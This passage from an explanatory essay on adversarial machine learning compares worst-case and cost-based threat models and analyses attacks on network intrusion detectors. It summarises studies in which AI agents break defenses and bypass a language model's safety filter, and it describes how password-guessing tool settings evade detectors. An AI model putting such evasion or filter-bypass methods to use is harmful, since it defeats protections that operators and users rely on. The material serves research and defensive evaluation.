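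The calculation's weak point is that it treats $p$ as fixed, while the worst-case argument is that $p$ depends on the defense. If criminals learn that the ordinary model is easy to fool, attacks could rise from one input in 10,000 to one in 100, and the company would have chosen the wrong model. A company using this calculation should therefore monitor $p$ and know how quickly it could switch models.

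The party doing the calculation may also not be the one that suffers the loss. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a company that sells malware detectors and a customer who has to pay a ransom after the detector misses an attack. The contract usually protects the seller, who loses very little, so a defense that isn't worth the money to the seller could still be worth it to the customer.

### Which decisions each argument governs

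The worst-case argument should govern claims about a defense. Researchers who say their defense withstands attack should test it against an attacker who knows how it works, even if no such attacker has appeared. The argument should also govern designs that are hard to change after release, such as a car's sensors or a model whose weights anyone can download, and systems where one successful attack would be disastrous.

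The economic argument is better for deciding what a company should fix first, how much accuracy to give up, and how to protect a mass-market service it can update within days. Apruzzese and colleagues accept both arguments. They think it is appropriate for researchers to assume attackers with perfect knowledge and reasonable for companies to put more common threats first.

They also reproduce a 2022 Twitter exchange that shows how people can talk past each other. Battista Biggio, who co-wrote the spam filter study described earlier, argued that research on adversarial examples is useful because it helps make attacks harder. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos bet that if someone used most published attacks at scale, his company would block them within hours and force the attacker to rewrite the tool. Biggio replied that it depends, and that his group had never tried to get past a real antivirus product.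 Berlin was thinking of criminals who send out malware in bulk, but many papers assume a subtle attacker, and a spy who wants one company's files might need only those few hours.

When recorded attacks don't match a threat model, that is a good reason not to use the model to set a budget, but a much weaker reason to stop using it to test claims about a defense.

### Cheaper attacks from AI agents

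*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* came out in December 2022, when attacking an unfamiliar defense usually required an expert. AI agents can now do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code for published image-classifier defenses and asked them to break the defenses. Their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of a set rewritten as homework exercises. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%.

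The attacks were also inexpensive. An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* puts the cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 51 cents per defense attacked, or about $4 per defense broken. These models are more than a year old, and current ones can presumably break more.

Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they wrote new algorithms for finding text that misleads a model whose weights the attacker has. The best one got 80% of a set of dangerous requests past a safety filter, compared with less than 50% for existing algorithms. Most of the progress came from recombining published methods, and the agents did much worse without a library of them. Attacks that nobody has used outside research can therefore still help an automated attacker.

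But agents also make ordinary hacking cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model from 18 months earlier, at about £65 per full attempt. If a method costs $c$ per attempt and succeeds with probability $s$, an attacker pays $c/s$ per success on average and will prefer the method with the lowest $c/s$. If agents cut the cost of gradient-based attacks and crude tricks by the same factor, the attacker's choice stays the same.

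Lower costs do change which targets are worth attacking, since an attack pays only if a success is worth more than $c/s$. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents will make it profitable to attack the many small or unusual systems that criminals used to ignore because attacking them took too much manual work.

The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients is therefore most likely to become outdated when three conditions hold: the model's weights are public, fooling the model gets the attacker most of the way to the goal, and defenders have closed the easier routes. Gmail's file sorter came close to meeting all three. *AutoAdvExBench* and *Claudini* measure what agents can do, so they can't show what criminals do with them. An input seldom shows how it was made, so a switch to gradients could go unnoticed for some time.

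*AutoAdvExBench* itself uses the inherited rules, including the 8/255 budget. A high score means an agent can do the work of a researcher who breaks defenses, but it doesn't mean a criminal would want to break them.

### Perturbation research outside security

Some researchers study small perturbations without an attacker in mind. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know whether image networks are smooth, and the answer is interesting even if no one exploits it. Biggio made a similar point in the exchange with Sophos, saying people should know that machine learning "is not learning what we expect it should learn."

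*AutoAdvExBench* has another such purpose: it is meant to give early warning of agents that can exploit more advanced AI systems. It uses image defenses partly because a computer can check the result by measuring the image classifier's accuracy. Its scores could serve that purpose even if nobody ever attacks an image classifier with an invisible change.

A lack of recorded attacks counts against work like this only when a paper uses a security threat to explain why its results matter, or when a company cites the results as evidence that its product is safe.

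## All the checks applied to one case: network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detector monitors an organization's network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. Intruders try to evade these detectors all the time, so researchers don't have to imagine an attacker. Many have nevertheless tested detectors against an attacker borrowed from image classification, who uses gradients to choose small changes to the model's input.

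### From packets to a score

Suppose an intruder already controls one computer on the network and types a command that scans other machines for open ports. The computer sends out packets, the small units in which data travels. A router copies the packets to a program that groups those passing between the same two endpoints into a flow, then summarizes each flow as a row of numbers, called features. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2026) shows a flow in which one machine sent 8 packets totaling 650 bytes and got back 7 totaling 513. A popular dataset has 80 features per flow, including its duration and the gaps between packets.

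A model turns the row into a score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score is high enough. In symbols,

$$\text{score} = f(\varphi(T(c))),$$

where $c$ is the intruder's command, $T$ is the traffic that results, $\varphi$ is the program that computes the features, and $f$ is the model. The image rules let an attacker add any small $\delta$ to the features $\varphi(T(c))$. An intruder can only choose a different command, because the router and the detector belong to somebody else. Intruders who controlled those machines too would have little need to fool the model.

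### Five inherited assumptions

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) point out that the image rules let an attacker change every feature freely and independently. Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy use such rules in two papers, though they doubt that the rules are realistic. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026, first posted in 2023), they measured how retraining affects an attack. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), they asked whether a simple enough detector needs any defense.

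| Assumption | What would contradict it | Where to look | What the literature reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient access | Intruders cannot get the model's weights | What the vendor sells or publishes; records of leaks | No concrete evidence that an intruder has used gradients, according to elShehaby and Matrawy |
| Free queries | Senders see neither scores nor alarms | The product's interfaces; alarm-handling records | Detectors are not built to answer outsiders, according to elShehaby and Matrawy |
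| Independent features | Altered rows that no traffic could produce | Protocol rules; recorded traffic | Up to 82% of computed attacks broke such rules in tests by Sheatsley and colleagues |
| Small norm budget | An easy evasion that changes the features a great deal | Attack tools run on a test network | A one-character change moved some features by over 400% in tests by Verkerken and colleagues |
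| Fixed model | Updates between preparing an attack and using it | The detector's update log | One day's retraining undid most of the damage in tests by elShehaby and Matrawy |

The evidence on queries comes mostly from reasoning about how detectors are designed. Apruzzese and colleagues call systems like these "invisible" because an ordinary user may not learn whether, when or why the model reacted. But an intruder whose connection suddenly drops does learn something. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) describes an attack that infers a detector's behavior from signals such as response times. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that these signals also vary with network load, and that an intruder must stay on the network for a long time to collect them, which makes discovery more likely. An attacker could also buy a commercial detector and query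 that copy without limit, although the target may have configured its own copy differently.

### Can working traffic produce the change?

A gradient attack produces a row of feature values, and the attacker then has to find traffic that matches them. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) credits earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues with explaining why success rates measured on feature values overstate what attackers can achieve. Changing a real object also changes features the attacker meant to leave alone. Adding one packet to the flow above raises the packet count as well as the byte count, changes the average packet size and may trigger a reply.

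Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules that link features from data. Their algorithm starts with every possible rule and deletes each one that a real record breaks. A typical remaining rule is that only flows using the TCP protocol can have TCP flags. Enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

Both this figure and the 82% are the highest values in tests on network and phishing data. An attacker can also plan around the rules. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), an attack that obeyed the rules succeeded every time on most of the inputs it tried. The rules therefore filter out careless attacks but may do little against an attacker who plans for them.

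A row can also satisfy the rules without resembling any traffic an intruder would send. Verkerken and colleagues showed this with Patator, which guesses passwords for SSH, a remote login service. With the option "persistent=1", Patator keeps guessing over one connection until the server closes it, by default after six failures. With "persistent=0", it opens a new connection for every guess. The researchers trained five kinds of model to recognize one setting and tested them on the other. All five recognized the setting they were trained on at least 99% of the time. The table shows how much of the other setting's traffic they detected.

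| Model | 2017 benchmark | 2018 benchmark | Home network | Home network, settings swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 0% | 49% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Training the same kind of model on every attack in the 2017 benchmark, instead of on Patator alone, reduced the 99% to below 0.1%.

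They then tried to imitate the change by editing features. One setting makes about six times as many guesses per connection, so they multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six and updated every feature that depends on them. The edited rows were consistent, but three of the five models detected none of them, even though they had trained on the kind of real traffic the rows were meant to imitate. A researcher relying on the edited rows would have reported an evasion that real traffic doesn't produce.

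Intruders with more privileges were not necessarily better at evading detection. Deliberately slowing the connection or dropping packets requires administrator rights, yet only one of the ten benchmark detectors failed completely across 24 combinations of such changes. Switching to Hydra, another password-guessing tool, requires no extra rights and got past six of the ten.

These experiments don't show that intruders change settings to evade detection. They also tested only the model, and a server's log of failed logins might reveal the guessing whichever setting the intruder used. But the experiments tested something an intruder could easily do. Verkerken and colleagues started from 316 papers, read the 201 that seemed to test attacks on detectors, and found none that clearly did this.

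### What ε allows on a flow

Every value in an image is a brightness on the same scale, while a flow's features include seconds, bytes, counts and yes-or-no flags. Researchers often put the numerical ones on a common scale by subtracting each feature's mean $\mu_j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

A budget of ε on $z_j$ then lets the attacker change the original feature by up to $\varepsilon\sigma_j$. If flow durations in the training data have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of up to 20 seconds. On a network with more uniform traffic, the same budget might allow only two seconds.

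Another common method scales each feature to the range from 0 to 1, so the change that ε allows depends on the most extreme record. While cleaning their data, elShehaby and Matrawy found four records out of millions in which the largest packet sent back by the target was around 6,000 bytes. Without those records, the maximum was 1,500. Under this method, keeping them would have raised the change allowed by an ε of 0.1 from 150 bytes to 600. The researchers removed the records and used standard deviations instead. With either method, an intruder can't set the size of these packets directly, because the target sends them.

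Researchers usually encode categories as columns of zeros and ones, so unless they add a rule against it, a budget of 0.5 lets an attack describe a flow as half web browsing and half remote login. Features also depend on one another. A flow that carries 650 bytes in two seconds has a rate of 325 bytes per second, so an attack that raises both the duration and the rate without changing the byte count describes a flow that cannot exist, however small the changes are.

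The sensitivity check described earlier would vary ε, but no value of ε solves these problems. In image research, the norm approximates what people notice, but nobody looks at a network flow to see whether it resembles the original. *PLAA* (2026) argues that malicious traffic has to follow protocol rules and that its similarity to the original traffic matters little. A better limit on the intruder is a list of the commands and tools that would achieve the same goal.

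### Lab traffic and real traffic

Both papers by elShehaby and Matrawy use CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset from 2018. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues examined it for errors. Their corrected version, which later researchers have used, fixes wrong labels and miscalculated features. The no-defense paper uses the corrected data, while the retraining study uses the original after its own cleaning, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

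Privacy concerns make real traffic hard to publish, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that most public datasets contain traffic emulated in a lab. It also cites an estimate that public datasets cover only 33% of known attacks.

The harmless traffic also matters because a detector learns to separate attacks from it. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) compared harmless traffic in three lab datasets with traffic from two real networks and concluded that good results on lab data don't guarantee good results in practice. The comparison is more than five years old, so it can't show how much traffic has changed since.

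Lab data can still reveal real weaknesses. Patator's two settings confused detectors on a home network with more than 35 devices much as they did on the benchmarks. To check whether a benchmark suits its network, a company can record a week of traffic and compare the distribution of each feature with the benchmark's, using the distance $D$ introduced earlier for attack categories. It should also count false alarms, since a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms for every million harmless flows.

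### Attacking yesterday's detector

In the retraining study, elShehaby and Matrawy built three detectors (a small neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine) and retrained them daily for three days on a random sample of old and new data. The attacker could alter features directly but had no up-to-date information about the detectors, so it computed the changes with gradients from the first day's model. The retraining data included no examples altered by the attacker.

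The table shows the share of malicious flows each detector caught when the attacker used projected gradient descent.

| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

elShehaby and Matrawy emphasize accuracy, which recovered to more than 90% for every detector within a day. The table is less reassuring, because the neural network still missed about one malicious flow in seven after two days.

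Accuracy also overstates the original damage. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58.4%, but it still caught 92% of malicious flows. The researchers had also altered the harmless flows in the test, and the published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about three quarters of them. The threat model was inherited from image research, including the goal of causing any wrong label. But an intruder wants malicious traffic to pass as harmless, and usually gains nothing when harmless traffic is flagged.

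The experiment also doesn't show that new data caused the recovery. Any change to the model might spoil an attack computed for the old one, so a useful control would be to retrain on the same data from a different random start. The paper gives no value of ε for these attacks, so readers can't tell whether a slightly larger perturbation would have kept working. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, attacks carried over between models of the same type trained on separate data 73% of the time on average for one method and 97% for another. If attacks carry over that well, one day's retraining may offer much less protection than the table suggests.

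Retraining shouldn't help much against an intruder who never used gradients. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, altered malicious packets without any knowledge of the detector. Across 48 detectors and periods of up to four years, the changes lowered detection where traffic had shifted since training, but some had the opposite effect. Verkerken and colleagues found that retraining on the new Patator traffic raised detection above 99.9%, but someone has to record and label that traffic first.

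### One hidden layer and thirty features

In the no-defense paper, elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations, varying the number of hidden layers from one to five, the number of features from 12 to 123, the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), the attack and ε. On average, deeper networks were easier to fool. The number of features had a less regular effect. Attacks sometimes succeeded more often with 12 features than with 30, but beyond 30 their success rates rose as features were added.

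The recommended detector has one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, attacks on it succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for four-layer networks and more than 60% for five-layer networks. These larger networks used all 123 features and were trained on attacked examples, the standard defense. The small detector also caught 99.9% of unaltered attacks.

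The comparison changes the depth, the number of features and the training method at once. It leaves out a small detector trained on attacked examples, so it can't show that the standard defense is worse than no defense.

The features result may partly come from the norm. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, the most an attacker can move the score is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

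If all the weights are the same size, an attacker can move the score 4.1 times as far with 123 features as with 30, because each feature has its own allowance for change. An intruder who can't change features independently doesn't get that benefit. Extra features might even help the defender, because an intruder has to keep more of them consistent.

ReLU raises a more serious doubt because its output is zero for any negative input. The slope there is also zero, which elShehaby and Matrawy say hides the gradient from the attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke seven image defenses whose apparent strength came from hidden gradients. All three attacks in the no-defense paper follow the gradient, so they can't show whether damaging changes are absent or just hard to find. The earlier test for weak attacks would be to compute changes on a network with a smoother activation function and try them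 on the ReLU detector. If they succeed much more than 30% of the time, the detector is weaker than the three attacks suggest.

elShehaby and Matrawy concede that their attacker is unrealistic, but argue that a detector that survives such a generous test should do even better in practice. This would follow if intruders could do only a subset of what the test allows. The Patator experiment suggests that they can also do things outside it.

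### Keep, amend or retire

Apruzzese and colleagues propose cost-driven threat modeling, which brings money and effort into these decisions. A designer estimates how likely an attack is by weighing its benefit to the attacker against the attacker's costs, including working time, then combines that likelihood with the possible damage to get the risk. A countermeasure is worth building if the risk justifies its cost, including upkeep.

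The same reasoning can help decide which inherited assumptions to keep, amend or retire. Each assumption can be tested by comparing the resources needed for an attack that relies on it with the fewest needed to reach the same goal without it. The first amount should include whatever the attacker must do to make the assumption true, such as stealing the model. An assumption should be kept if relying on it takes fewer resources for some attacker worth defending against, or would once defenders block the alternatives. It should be amended if attackers have a limited version of the ability it assumes, and the threat model should state that limit. It should be retired if real traffic rules the ability out, or if gaining the ability takes more resources than the attack is worth.

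For an outside intruder facing a private detector, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Assumption | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient access | Amend: assume it only if the model is public, for sale or likely to leak | Mostly argument |
| Free queries | Amend: allow delayed hints from the target, and unlimited queries only to a copy | Mostly argument |
| Independent features | Retire | Measurement, plus the definitions of the features |
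| Small norm budget | Retire: use a list of commands and tools instead | Measurement, mainly on password guessing |
| Fixed model | Amend: state how often the detector retrains, and test both old and fresh attacks | Measurement over three days |

None of the five holds up unchanged, but these verdicts apply only to estimating what intruders will do, not to testing claims about a defense. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Giovanni Apruzzese co-wrote three of the works used here, and elShehaby and Matrawy ran both of the main experiments.

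An invented example shows how expected losses can guide a security budget. Suppose an undetected intrusion costs a company $1 million. If the yearly chance of an intrusion that uses gradients is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 a year. If the yearly chance of an intrusion that uses an unfamiliar command or tool is 2%, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. Spending $10,000 a year to record and label traffic from common attack tools would pay off if it prevented more than half of that $20,000 loss. Spending the same amount on gradient attacks could save at most $100 a year. This comparison depends almost entirely on the two probabilities, and none of the studies here measures either one. The company can at least find out which commands its detector misses by running the tools on its own network and recording the traffic at the router.
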